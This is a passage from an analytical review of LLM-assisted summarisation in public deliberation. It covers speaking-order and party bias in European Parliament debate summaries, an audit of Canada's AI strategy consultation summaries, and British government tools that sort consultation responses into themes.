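ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*x*².

The squared term lets the curve dip and rise again. For Phi-4, the three coefficients were −1.763, −3.521 and 4.523. Halfway through the debate, the right-hand side is therefore −1.763 − 1.761 + 1.131 = −2.39, which corresponds to a score of 0.08. The left half of the table below shows the results of the same calculation for the other models and positions in the debate. The right half is for a method with an extra layer of summarising, which we describe later.

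| Model | First speaker | Middle | Last | First, two-level | Middle, two-level | Last, two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The score levels on the fitted curves are rough. Mistral's actual average was 0.07, which is below every point on its curve, so the curve overstates its scores. A score of 0.25 also doesn't mean that a quarter of the speech reached the summary. The shapes of the curves are more informative. For Phi-4, the last speaker scores nearly four times as high as one in the middle.

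A debate on a report in the European Parliament typically opens with the rapporteur (the member who steered the text through committee) and a European Commissioner. Spokespeople for the political groups follow, then individual members, and the Commissioner and the rapporteur usually speak again at the end. A summariser that gives more weight to the start and end of a debate will therefore favour the people responsible for the proposal over the backbenchers who may object to it, even if it gives no extra weight to a speaker's authority.

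Some of the apparent bias towards certain places in the speaking order could be a reasonable judgement about content. Opening and closing speeches may be longer, and they set out what the debate is about, so a good human summariser might also rely on them. The regression includes a speaker's place and the summarising method, but not speech length or the speaker's role.

Summarising the same texts in different orders separates the effect of position from that of content. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, took 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise each set in all six possible orders. The prompt asked for an overview that "fairly represents all sides". An article's semantic similarity to the summary, measured by BERTScore, was on average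 0.02 to 0.04 higher when the article came first than when it came second or third. This effect was modest, with order accounting for 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Order had no significant effect on two other measures, word overlap and factual consistency.

In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) question earlier evidence that summaries neglect the middle of their source. They argue that much of it came from matching pairs of adjacent words, which fails when a summary rephrases the source. On one set of news summaries, human annotators had also chosen only half of the source sentences that this method picked out, compared with 78 per cent for a model that reads the source and summary sentences together. When the researchers joined two documents and then swapped their order, the number of sentences that the summarising models used from a document changed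 by less than one, usually in favour of whichever document came second.

This is a fair objection to the older studies, but it doesn't refute the parliamentary one. BERTScore does not depend on exact wording, and paraphrase is unlikely to explain a score near zero for a whole speech. Also, with only two documents, there is no middle for a summary to leave out, whereas the debates in the 2025 version had 32 speeches on average and up to 70. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent order effect, but this is similarly weak evidence about debates because it used lists of short comments.

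A debate's length probably plays a part, but the evidence is unclear. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) tested mostly small open models on 2,773 English and French conversations, from customer service calls to council meetings, and reported stronger bias in shorter conversations. However, its bias formula takes a weighted average over the sentences that the summary skipped, then divides by the number of skipped sentences again. A long meeting has many more skipped sentences than a short chat, so it would score lower almost automatically.

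Newer models are much better at finding things in the middle of a long input. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst positions. In earlier work, GPT-3.5's accuracy had dropped by more than 20 points when the answer was in the middle. Accuracy varied even less for models that reason at length before answering. Results were generally worse for small models and for languages other than English.

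The models of late 2026 are likely to do better on the parliamentary test than GPT-4.1 did, and GPT-5's relatively good results on debates are consistent with that. But until somebody repeats the test with these models, there is too little evidence to conclude that the problem is going away. Answering a question means finding one relevant document, while a summariser has to divide limited space among dozens of relevant speeches. A model could retrieve any speech on request and still leave half of them out of a summary.

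### Asking for equal attention, and building it in

One of the methods used the simplest remedy, an instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". In the revised study, this had no significant effect on the bias from speaking order.

In the 2025 version, the instruction raised the average score of Claude's summaries from 0.239 to 0.258. On the fitted curve, however, only the first speakers gained, rising from 0.33 to 0.37. Those in the middle stayed at 0.21, and the last speakers fell from 0.23 to 0.21, so the higher average can be misleading about whether the instruction worked. With GPT-4.1, the score for the middle speakers did rise, from 0.20 to 0.29, though the last speakers gained much less. The instruction barely affected the small models.

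It is unclear why the instruction fails. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) found that the preference for certain positions in the input was even stronger in Llama 2 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, which suggests that it comes from the first stage of training. If so, one sentence in a prompt has to counteract a preference formed early in training. The instruction also gives the model a goal but no procedure, such as listing the speakers and checking off each one, as a human clerk would do.

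Two-level hierarchical summarisation first turns each speech into a record. It then summarises the issues from all the records, and separately the positions, the arguments and the proposals, before combining the results into a debate summary. As the table shows, this nearly flattened the curves. The figure for middle speakers in Phi-4's summaries rose from 0.08 to 0.13, level with the other speakers.

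There are a few plausible reasons for this. The records are all short and have the same form, so a long opening speech no longer takes up most of the input. At the second level, each member's position is one entry in a list, which the model can go through more easily than a full transcript. By the final step, the model is reading four short texts arranged by type of content, so the original order of the speakers matters much less. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize the form itself, which they took from political science research on bargaining, and point out that earlier hierarchical methods had failed on documents without such a structure.

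In the revised study, skipping the extra level and stopping after the individual records made the dip in the middle worse for Phi-4 and Gemma 3, another small model. In the 2025 version, regrouping the records under headings without summarising each heading had weaker and mostly insignificant effects.

Greater equality can also come from treating the favoured speakers worse. Two-level summarising raised the scores of GPT-4.1's middle and last speakers without lowering anyone's scores, but with Claude it mainly lowered the first speakers' scores, from 0.33 to 0.26, and did not help the middle speakers. With Phi-4, the last speakers' scores fell from 0.32 to 0.12. The revised study likewise found lower scores for early speakers with the large models. A parliament might accept this for the sake of fairness, but it should know that some members will be reported less well than before. The comparison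 is also slightly unfair to the method, because its summaries were often shorter and so had less room for every speaker. Claude's fell from 24 to 20 per cent of the source's length.

Summarising in batches could have left the ten objectors on Mill Street out of the summary. Here all the positions go into one list, so ten people who share an objection at least appear together. This doesn't help a member who holds a view alone, and the model that summarises the list may well leave that view out.

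### Language and party

Speakers of languages with less text available for training models were represented less well in the summaries, whichever method the researchers used, although the effect was smaller than that of speaking order. The models' weaker reading of languages such as Maltese cannot be the direct cause, because the gap also appeared when they worked from the Parliament's official translations.

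The translated speeches, or the people who gave them, must differ from the others in some way. Translators sometimes worked through a third language, which may have made the speeches less clear, and members from small countries may have given shorter or more specialised speeches. The study cannot separate these explanations. A parliament could not close the gap just by paying for good translation before summarising.

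After allowing for speaking order, the researchers found that most models represented speeches from left-of-centre groups more completely than those from other groups. In the 2025 version of the paper, Claude showed the widest differences, representing The Left most completely and Identity and Democracy, a far-right group, noticeably less so. In the revised version, all the Claude summaries again showed the tendency to favour left-of-centre groups.

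For Phi-4, the gap between parties became visible only under hierarchical summarising. With the simpler methods, the model left out so many speakers because of when they spoke that too little remained to compare parties. Correcting this larger bias made the party gap measurable, but does not appear to have created it. If a parliament tests a poor summariser and finds no partisan slant, the reason might be that the summariser leaves out too many speakers from all parties for a slant to show.

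The revision uses precision and recall for each group to separate omission from misrepresentation. The left-of-centre groups had higher recall, so more of what they said reached the summary. There is little sign that the models attributed to right-wing members things they hadn't said, so the researchers describe the bias as one of inclusion. A speaker who is absent from the summary gets a recall of 0 but a precision of 1, because a summary can't misreport someone it never mentions. This is sensible for one person, but it inflates the average precision of a group whose members are often left out. Averaging precision only over the speakers who do appear would better show how accurately the models reported them.

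Higher recall for left-wing speeches also does not prove that the models are biased towards the left. The party regression controls for speaking order but not for the length of a speech or how plainly the speaker stated a position. A short, sarcastic speech is harder to fit into a form with fields for "position" and "proposal" than one that lists three demands. Qwen3 might also be better at recognising left-wing arguments when it rebuilds the speeches. Researchers could test some of this by swapping the names and party labels on a set of speeches. If the same speeches kept their advantage under different labels, bias towards the party itself would be an unlikely cause.

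The political pattern is different in translation. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon used 1.5 million sentences in 21 languages from European Parliament speeches and found that models translated the majority parties of both left and right better than outsider parties. If a parliament used one model to translate its debates and another to summarise them, speeches by a member of a small right-wing party might be represented less well at both stages.

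### Speakers or positions?

All these results measure how well a summary covers each speaker, not how well it covers each position. If ten members make the same objection and the summary names three of them, it leaves out seven speakers but keeps the objection. A reader still learns the argument, but not how many members made it. A summary can also give every speaker a clause and have no room left for anyone's reasons. Equal coverage of speakers is a reasonable goal for a record that voters use to check on their own member, but less so for a briefing to a minister.

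Three members of the same team and a fourth researcher tried to measure the arguments directly in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026). They treat each provision under debate as a point that other arguments support or attack. A model maps these arguments separately for the transcript and the summary, and a formula gives each provision a strength between 0 and 1 in each, where 0.5 means evenly balanced. In one debate from the 2006–2008 period, a sample of seven provisions had strengths between 0.47 and 0.60 in the transcript, but between 0.82 and 1.00 in the summary by Claude Haiku. The summary created a false consensus by making provisions that members had contested look overwhelmingly popular.

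Part of that jump may come from the formula. In the simplest case, with *m* supporting and *n* attacking arguments that nobody else disputes or backs up, the strength is

0.5 + (0.8ⁿ − 0.8ᵐ) / 2.

Three arguments for a provision and one against give a value of 0.64. Thirty for and ten against, the same ratio, give only 0.55, because both powers shrink towards zero as the number of arguments grows. A long debate will therefore tend to look more balanced than a short summary of it, even if the summary keeps the proportions exactly. The map's accuracy also depends on the model that draws it. Claude Haiku, the model used, matched the human labels for 68 per cent of pairs of arguments, though even the human annotators agreed with each other on only 77 per cent.

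A plain count of arguments is less vulnerable to this, and it shows a milder effect. In the same debate, the average share of arguments in favour of a provision was 50 per cent in the transcript, 52 per cent in the summary by the larger Claude Sonnet and 65 per cent in Haiku's. Haiku still tilted considerably towards the proposals under debate, but the researchers scored only two debates, and in the other its tilt was smaller, from 53 to 58 per cent.

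One provision asked the Commission and member states to continue a programme for better regulation. On this provision, the map of Sonnet's summary contains six critical arguments, three of them from Kyriacos Triantaphyllides, who thought the report served large companies at the expense of social protection. The map of Haiku's summary has one criticism, also from Triantaphyllides, and its supporting material includes a sentence that begins "The consensus seemed to be". Both summaries had a BERTScore of 0.84.

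## Canada's AI strategy consultation: an audit of the official summaries

In October 2025, the Canadian government asked the public what its next national AI strategy should contain. It received more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 participants, and officials used language models to help turn them into a report. The government also published the answers, and in April 2026 Mahajan compared them with the official summaries for two of the report's eight topics. Mahajan concluded that the summaries represented the public worse than a few randomly chosen responses would have, and that the people missing from them were mostly critics of AI. A later version of the paper reverses the first conclusion but keeps the second.

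### From 64,600 answers to six sentences

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, asked 26 questions on topics such as research, security and public trust. The questions drew an average of about 2,500 answers each, and 83 per cent of participants wrote as individuals. The report came out on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026).

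ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) explains how the department handled the responses. Four models (Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) helped sort them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and checked that the system put at least 90 per cent of responses in the right category. Outside researchers suggested using reports from an expert task force to refine "the search for meaningful minority opinions". ISED then drafted the report partly from the models' wording, but it has not disclosed which sentences came from a model. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost points out in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that it has not published the prompts or the review procedures either.

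The 90 per cent target does little to protect rare views. One group that Mahajan identified made up 7 per cent of the respondents on public trust, and the system could have put all of them in the wrong category and still met the target.

Mahajan audited two official summaries, one on education and skills and the other on safe AI and public trust. Each is six sentences long. The education summary condenses 2,496 responses into just over 100 words, and the trust summary condenses 2,757 into about 90. Each response combines one person's answers to up to three questions. Across both topics, the responses came from 2,861 people, about a quarter of all participants.

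Before starting, Mahajan removed duplicates, off-topic responses, responses shorter than five words, and responses in French (71 on education and 83 on trust). Excluding French responses is a weakness in an audit of whose views get left out, especially in Canada. Excluding the shortest responses also matters, because the audit found that short responses were poorly represented in the summaries.

### A threshold that moves with the scores

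Coverage is again a response's highest cosine similarity to any sentence of the summary, so similarities of 0.31, 0.44, 0.28, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.40 with the six sentences give a coverage of 0.62. Mahajan counts a participant as excluded if their coverage is below

τ = mean coverage − one standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean.

Suppose five people have coverage of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30. The mean is 0.56 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the threshold is 0.42 and only the last person counts as excluded. If a better summary raises everyone's coverage by 0.20, the threshold also rises by 0.20, to 0.62. The last person, now at 0.50, still counts as excluded, so the exclusion rate stays at 20 per cent.

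The audit's headline exclusion rates, 16.9 per cent for education and 15.3 per cent for trust, are therefore very weak evidence of the quality of these summaries. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16 per cent of the values lie more than one standard deviation below the mean, so superb and terrible summaries would probably have produced similar rates.

Mahajan also tried other thresholds. A bell curve would put 2.3 per cent of people at least two standard deviations below the mean. The actual figures were 1.6 per cent for education and 4.6 per cent for trust. The trust figure is twice the expected share, which suggests that the trust responses included a distinct group with little in common with any sentence of the summary.

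### Who fell below the threshold

To find out who these people were, Mahajan used embeddings to group similar responses into clusters, nine for education and seven for trust. He then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to name each cluster based on its ten most typical responses. The share of people below the threshold varied widely between clusters.

| Topic | Cluster | Below the threshold |
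|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building trust through education and regulation | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 78.6% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 0.7% |
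| Education | AI integration in education systems | 0.3% |

The definition of the threshold can't explain a gap between 88 per cent and zero. The same clusters also did worst when Mahajan moved the threshold, changed the number of clusters or used different embedding models. The results for individuals were less stable, so the audit is much better evidence about groups than about any particular person. Two other embedding models agreed with the main one on 86 to 91 per cent of people, but this is partly because most people are above the threshold whichever model is used. If each model excludes about 16 per cent, then roughly 30 to 45 per cent of the people excluded under one model would be included under another.

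Mahajan describes an "unambiguous" pattern in which the summaries excluded critics of AI and included people closer to mainstream policy, but two clusters don't fit it. The summaries covered the 304 people sceptical of AI in education about as well as its supporters. Half of the "trust through transparency and regulation" cluster, roughly 126 people, fell below the threshold, although the first two sentences of the trust summary are about transparency, certification standards and independent audits. These people make up about 30 per cent of everyone below the threshold on trust. GPT-4o-mini may have given their cluster a misleading name, or they may have phrased a familiar opinion in an unfamiliar way, so a low score does not always mean that the summary left an opinion out.

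Mahajan acknowledges this limit and treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. In the paper's example, a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". Mahajan fairly regards this as generalisation rather than exclusion, but it also clearly softens the original statement.

### What the two summaries did with the critics

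The summary on trust does include scepticism. Its last sentence begins "Many expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and adds that these people demanded strict regulation, penalties for non-compliance and frameworks that uphold Canadian values. The sceptics received slightly more than their proportional share of the text. The "distrust" and "rejection" clusters together contain 514 people, or 19 per cent of the respondents, and this sentence takes up 19 of the summary's 89 words, or 21 per cent.

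But the sentence describes sceptics who want more regulation. According to Mahajan, the 193 people in the "distrust" cluster distrust the structures that govern AI and question whether anyone can hold technology companies accountable. Some of them may doubt that more rules would help. The omission resembles the Mill Street summary that reported the objection to cost but left out the objection on principle. A minister who read only the official summary could conclude that strict enough regulation would satisfy everybody who objected. This cluster's proportional share of an 89-word summary would be only six words, but even "Some doubted that oversight would work" would have helped.

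The education summary has a more serious problem. It opens with "The respondents had a clear view" and explains that Canada needs broad digital literacy for everyone and advanced AI expertise for specialists. People who object to technology in schools are unlikely to share that view. The summary mentions job losses, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency", but only as concerns "reinforcing the need for human-centred education". False consensus often arises in this way, when objections to a programme are presented as arguments for a better version of it.

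Mahajan used GPT-4o-mini to check directly for this kind of problem in how the education summary treated the three pairs of clusters that were furthest apart. The model classified the summary as acknowledging both sides for two of the pairs. For the third pair, workforce skills and the critique of educational technology, it found only the case for workforce skills.

The same model judged that four of the six education sentences softened the most similar participant responses and that one reversed them. The supposed reversal looks more like softening. In the official sentence, respondents emphasised critical thinking and similar skills "over narrow technical training", while the participants with the closest responses wanted such skills to replace AI training altogether. GPT-4o-mini's judgements on trust varied too much between repeated runs for Mahajan to use, so the audit has no reliable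 measure of changes in stance for that topic, which had the worst-covered cluster. Even consistent judgements could have been wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

The government's questions may explain part of the pattern. ISED asked how Canada could "build public trust in AI technologies" and "enhance AI literacy". Someone who thinks that people are right to distrust AI, or that it has no place in schools, disagrees with the premise of these questions. If officials sort responses by what people want the government to do, that person's response has no obvious category. A response from a sceptic who accepts the premise and asks for safeguards is much easier to categorise. This might be why one sceptical cluster did so well on education while another did so badly, though nobody seems to have tested it.

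### Six randomly chosen participants

The April paper claimed that both official summaries did worse than chance. Mahajan picked six participants at random, treated their responses as a six-sentence summary, and calculated every participant's coverage. He repeated this 2,000 times and averaged the results. The official summary's coverage was 9.1 per cent lower than this average for education and 8.0 per cent lower for trust.

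This comparison was unfair to the government in two ways. First, embeddings respond to style as well as content, and six members of the public write more like other members of the public than a government department does. An ideal summary in official prose might therefore score lower than an ordinary response written in the same informal language as the rest. Second, the random responses could be much longer than the official sentences, which average about 16 words. Each response could answer three questions, and a long response on several subjects has more chances to resemble someone else's.

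Mahajan's methods include a version of the official summary rewritten in a different style, to separate the effect of wording from that of content, but the main text gives no result for it. The later version of the paper does control for length, by comparing the summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The official summaries had higher average coverage than the random text, although the difference was statistically significant only with some embedding models. The claim that the government did worse than chance should therefore be dropped. The finding about clusters still holds in the later version, where low coverage is concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrust technology and its oversight.

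The revision also adds a more useful comparison, with extracts that a program selected from participants' own responses, up to the length of the official summary. Mahajan tested the extracts on responses that had not been used to select them. They covered these responses better than the official summary did, both on average and for the worst-covered responses. Some of the improvement may come from style, since the extracts are in the public's own words. Disconnected extracts might also be less useful to a minister than prose of the same length. Still, the result is good evidence that the length of the official summaries did not by itself make such uneven coverage unavoidable.

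### Moving the whole crowd

Coverage is measured for one response at a time. To compare all the responses with the whole summary, the April version also uses the Wasserstein distance, sometimes called the earth mover's distance. This measure treats each response as a small pile of earth and each summary sentence as a hole, with positions given by their embeddings. The holes are all the same size and together hold exactly all the earth. The distance reflects the least work needed to fill them.

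A two-sentence summary of the Mill Street comments might have one sentence for the seventy supporters and one for the thirty opponents. If each comment lies exactly on its own side's sentence, and the two sentences are one unit apart, everyone has perfect coverage. But each sentence can be assigned only fifty comments, so twenty supporters' comments must be assigned to the opponents' sentence, one unit away. Mahajan's version squares the distances and averages them over all hundred comments, which gives 20 × 1² / 100 = 0.2 instead of zero.

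This measure has a version of the proportional standard built into it. In a six-sentence summary, each sentence has to stand for a sixth of the respondents, or about 17 per cent. A sentence about the 7 per cent who distrust oversight would also have to stand for another 10 per cent who made some other point, which could increase the distance. A government that tried to minimise the Wasserstein distance might therefore have a reason to leave out the people whose absence the audit criticises.

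### Low recall in any short summary

The audit also compared concepts, using a program that extracted about 2,270 distinct key phrases from the responses on each topic and 30 from each summary. Precision is the share of the summary's phrases that also appear in the responses, and recall is the share of the responses' phrases that also appear in the summary.

| Topic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
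| Education | 76.7% | 13.2% |
| Trust | 83.3% | 18.2% |

Mahajan calls this pattern "inconsistent with good-faith compression", arguing that a fair summary would have roughly equal precision and recall. This is a serious accusation, and the numbers do not support it. Suppose the Mill Street comments contain 40 distinct phrases and a good summary uses five, four of them from the comments. Its precision is 4/5, or 80 per cent, and its recall is 4/40, or 10 per cent, though the writer has done nothing wrong. Almost any short summary that sticks to what people wrote will have high precision and low recall, because it has room for only a few of their phrases.

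On education, the summary contained 30 phrases and the public responses contained 2,272. If each summary phrase could match only one response phrase, recall could not have exceeded 1.3 per cent (30/2,272). The reported figure is ten times higher, so one summary phrase must often have matched many similar response phrases. Even so, for recall to equal precision, each summary phrase would have had to match about 58 different response phrases.

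Recall also counts a phrase used by one person the same as a phrase used by hundreds. A list of common slogans and a careful account of the main disagreements could get the same score. A comparison with other summaries of the same length would help, since a recall of 13 per cent would be informative if another writer's summary had reached 25 per cent.

Mahajan also had GPT-4o-mini compare 20 matched concepts on each topic with the originals. It judged that 15 on each topic had kept their meaning. Five were softer in the education summary and four in the trust summary, mostly in language about urgency, opposition and risk. The samples are small and include only concepts that reached the summary in some form, but these results are more relevant to dissent than the recall figures.

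### Short, unusual and forceful responses

The summaries covered people who wrote little less well. After adjusting for other features of the text, Mahajan estimates that being in the shortest fifth of responses lowered coverage by 0.039 on education and 0.037 on trust, while being unusual within one's own cluster lowered it by 0.010 on education and 0.006 on trust. Average coverage of the best- and worst-covered clusters listed for trust differed by 0.34, about nine times the estimated effect of a short response.

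The estimates for unusual responses are hard to interpret. In a separate regression, unusualness was the strongest predictor, and coverage fell by 0.083 on education and 0.070 on trust for each standard deviation increase in unusualness. The results probably differ because the first analysis, according to its methods, adjusts for unusualness itself, which leaves very little of its effect to estimate. The estimates for short responses have the same problem, since the analysis also adjusts for word count.

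The penalties for short and unusual responses may partly come from cosine similarity rather than from the government's summaries. A summary that mentioned calls for a ban would fully represent the response "Ban it in schools", but a text that short may still score poorly against any long official sentence. Similarly, a response that differs from all the others will probably differ from the summary too, no matter who wrote the summary.

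Forceful wording was associated with higher coverage, by 0.023 on education and 0.025 on trust. Mahajan identified it by words such as "must", "essential" and "critical", which are common in policy documents and also appear in the official summaries. Cautious words such as "perhaps" and "I think" were also associated with slightly higher coverage. Mahajan warns in the paper's discussion that people who use "direct rather than hedged language" are less well covered, but the estimates show the opposite.

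People who fell below the threshold on one topic were more likely to fall below it on the other. Of the 2,392 people who responded on both education and trust, 154 fell below both thresholds, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan takes this as a sign that exclusion depends partly on how a person writes. That may be so, but people who reject AI presumably reject it on both topics, so their opinions could also explain the overlap.

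### From "divided" to "general consensus"

The audit covers only twelve sentences of the official report, and disagreement appears elsewhere in the report. The "Overall Considerations" passage describes stakeholders as "divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks". Somebody whose distrust is missing from the trust summary might feel better represented by this passage. Mahajan could have added it to the summaries to see whether the critical clusters' scores rose.

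The shorter the text, however, the less disagreement it includes. In the report's conclusion, ISED describes a "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by standards, audits and literacy programmes. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, calls this "a rather convenient consensus" around the direction the government was probably taking anyway. Scassa found repeated calls for regulation in the body of the report, but the conclusion mostly mentions softer tools. ISED warns that its conclusions are not "a granular view" of the consultation.

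A shorter version on the department's website, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, omits more of the skepticism. On investment, the full report contains the sentence "However, skepticism runs deep" and mentions many warnings of an AI bubble. The web version has only a recommendation to "Pursue sustainable, sovereignty-focused growth over hype-driven scaling". On trust, it drops the "strong skepticism" and leaves only advice to enforce compliance and expand AI literacy. A list of recommendations has little room for the views of people who do not want AI at all. Staff may well have written the web version without using a model.

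Michael Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, found similar softening in the official summary of the task force's 32 reports, which ISED had analysed with the same system. The experts disagreed about regulation. Some wanted the government to move quickly, and others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and disadvantage Canadian firms. The official summary describes "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation, and mentions no dispute. Geist's informal comparison relied on summaries by ChatGPT and Perplexity. He had asked both for areas of disagreement, so it is unsurprising that they reported more. But the experts' reports are public, so the omission is easy to confirm.

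None of these documents shows how many people were on each side. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, an analysis by a technology news site, tried to fill this gap by counting keywords. Terms related to economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and terms related to harms in 34.6 per cent. These figures make it hard to treat concern about harm as marginal, but a keyword count can't show whether the public is divided or the same people mention both. It also can't show whether someone who writes "ethics" wants better AI or no AI.

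### Models, staff and the missing comparison

Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way language models summarise, but models and civil servants produced the published text together, and Scassa notes that people also put a spin on things without AI. A model may have dropped the distrust of oversight when it sorted the responses, or an official may have cut it later. ISED's intermediate results would show which happened, but they are not public.

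The audit also has no summary written entirely by people for comparison. This is a serious gap because a department might reasonably accept a model's flawed summary if its own staff would have made the same mistakes. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of AI-generated answers based on Reddit discussions, cites earlier research in which both the models' summaries and the reference summaries used to judge them underrepresented some perspectives. Having people write the summaries therefore probably wouldn't solve the problem.

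ISED does not seem to have responded publicly to the audit. When BetaKit asked the minister's office how the department had weighted the responses, a spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data but did not comment on the weighting. The government launched its strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. There is no evidence that a different summary would have changed the strategy, and officials had the full set of responses to consult.

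Some critics of the consultation are missing from those responses. More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter objecting to the short deadline, the make-up of the task force and the wording of the survey. According to Scassa, the group said it would boycott the consultation and later set up its own. An audit that compares a summary with the submissions misses anyone who refused to submit.

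Nobody appears to have repeated the audit independently, although the responses are public. Mahajan has released a free tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, which shows officials which responses a draft summary covers poorly so that they can revise it. A more informative next step would be to have a few experienced civil servants and a current model separately write six-sentence summaries of the same 2,757 responses about trust. If the civil servants also left out the people who distrust oversight, the length of the summary or the government's question would be a more likely cause than the model.

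## British government tools that sort consultation responses into themes

Mahajan's audit of the Canadian consultation had no human analysis of the same responses to compare with the official summaries. Two British government teams have compared their tools with human readers and published the results. Both tools sort responses into themes, and officials then write the report. A view can therefore be lost before anyone starts writing, either because the list of themes omits it or because the tool assigns it to the wrong theme.

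The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult. The Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The tools' main attraction is saving time. The government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025).

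In a 2024 trial by Australia's corporate regulator, staff and the AI model Llama 2 each summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors gave the staff summaries 81 per cent of the available points and Llama 2's summaries 47 per cent, but that model was soon obsolete.

### How Consult builds its list of themes

The official transparency record, DSIT's *Consult*, describes a chain of prompts to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The model first adds background to the consultation question, then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then reads the responses in batches grouped by that label and lists the topics in each batch. It merges these lists into a much shorter one and rewords the topics in neutral language. Officials review the list and can add, merge, split or rename themes. Finally, the model rereads every response and assigns it any number of themes from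 the approved list, giving a reason for each choice.

Grouping responses by whether they agree or disagree should help dissenters. In mixed batches, the model could miss the ten Mill Street residents who objected on principle. But they are a third of the thirty opponents, so the model is much less likely to miss them when it processes the opponents' responses separately.

The neutral rewording is riskier. DSIT's example is a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, where one topic might be "freedom of choice". Someone who thinks restrictions violate freedom of choice and someone who thinks advertising undermines it could both get this label. On Mill Street, "too expensive" and "worth the money" would both become something like "cost of the scheme", and a chart of the most common themes would not show which view people had expressed.

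The agree/disagree label can restore this information if officials use it to break down each theme. This works well when a person's view of the theme matches their view of the proposal. But a resident who supports the closure and thinks it costs too much would count as a supporter who mentioned cost, just like one who thinks it is good value. The two labels also have no obvious place for someone who wants the plan to go further or who rejects the question. In DSIT's first test, the model's label matched a senior adviser's only about 85 per cent of the time, although human labellers did about as well.

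CAT can avoid some of these problems by listing themes separately for people who agreed and people who disagreed in a multiple-choice question. Respondents state their own position, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

### F1 and the rare theme

Both teams use F1 to measure how well their tools assign themes. F1 combines precision and recall, as in the European Parliament study. Here, precision is the share of the tool's labels that a human reviewer accepts, and recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. If a reviewer labels a response with the themes cost, safety and principle, and the tool assigns only cost and safety, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

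F1 is a reasonable measure of overall accuracy, but it barely registers the loss of a rare theme. Suppose that reviewers assign 2,000 labels in total, 20 of them for a rare theme. A tool that gets the other 1,980 right and never uses the rare theme has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.99, so

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.99 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.995.

Everyone who held the rare view has vanished from the results, and the score has fallen by half a point in a hundred.

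This calculation pools all the labels, whereas the British teams calculate F1 for each response and then take the average. The penalty is still small. If there were 2,000 responses with one theme each, the twenty would score 0 and the average would be 0.99. If each of the twenty had also made two common points that the tool caught, they would score 0.8 each and the average would be 0.998. Neither team reports the average of F1 scores calculated for each theme, which would make the loss obvious. With ten themes, nine perfect and one missing, that average would be 0.9.

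### The Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures

Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with about 2,000 responses to six questions. Four officials approved the themes. Six reviewers then looked at each response with Consult's themes already ticked beside it, and corrected the ticks where they disagreed. Makinson and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.76, with a margin of error of 0.01, and say that reviewers made no changes to 60 per cent of responses.

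DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025), the press release on the trial, describes the results as "nearly identical" after expert review. This is fair for the ranking of themes, which the evaluation treats as the main influence on policy recommendations. On average, themes moved about one place or less, though on four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places.

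The evaluation gives counts for individual themes only for Question 2, chosen because it had the fewest themes. It identifies the themes by letter and does not calculate how well Consult found each one, but this can be calculated from the numbers of labels that reviewers added and removed. Consult assigned the rarest theme to six responses. Reviewers removed one of these labels and added five, so Consult had found five of the ten correct labels.

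| Themes on Question 2 | Reviewers' labels | Found by Consult | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three most common | 721 | 600 | 83% |
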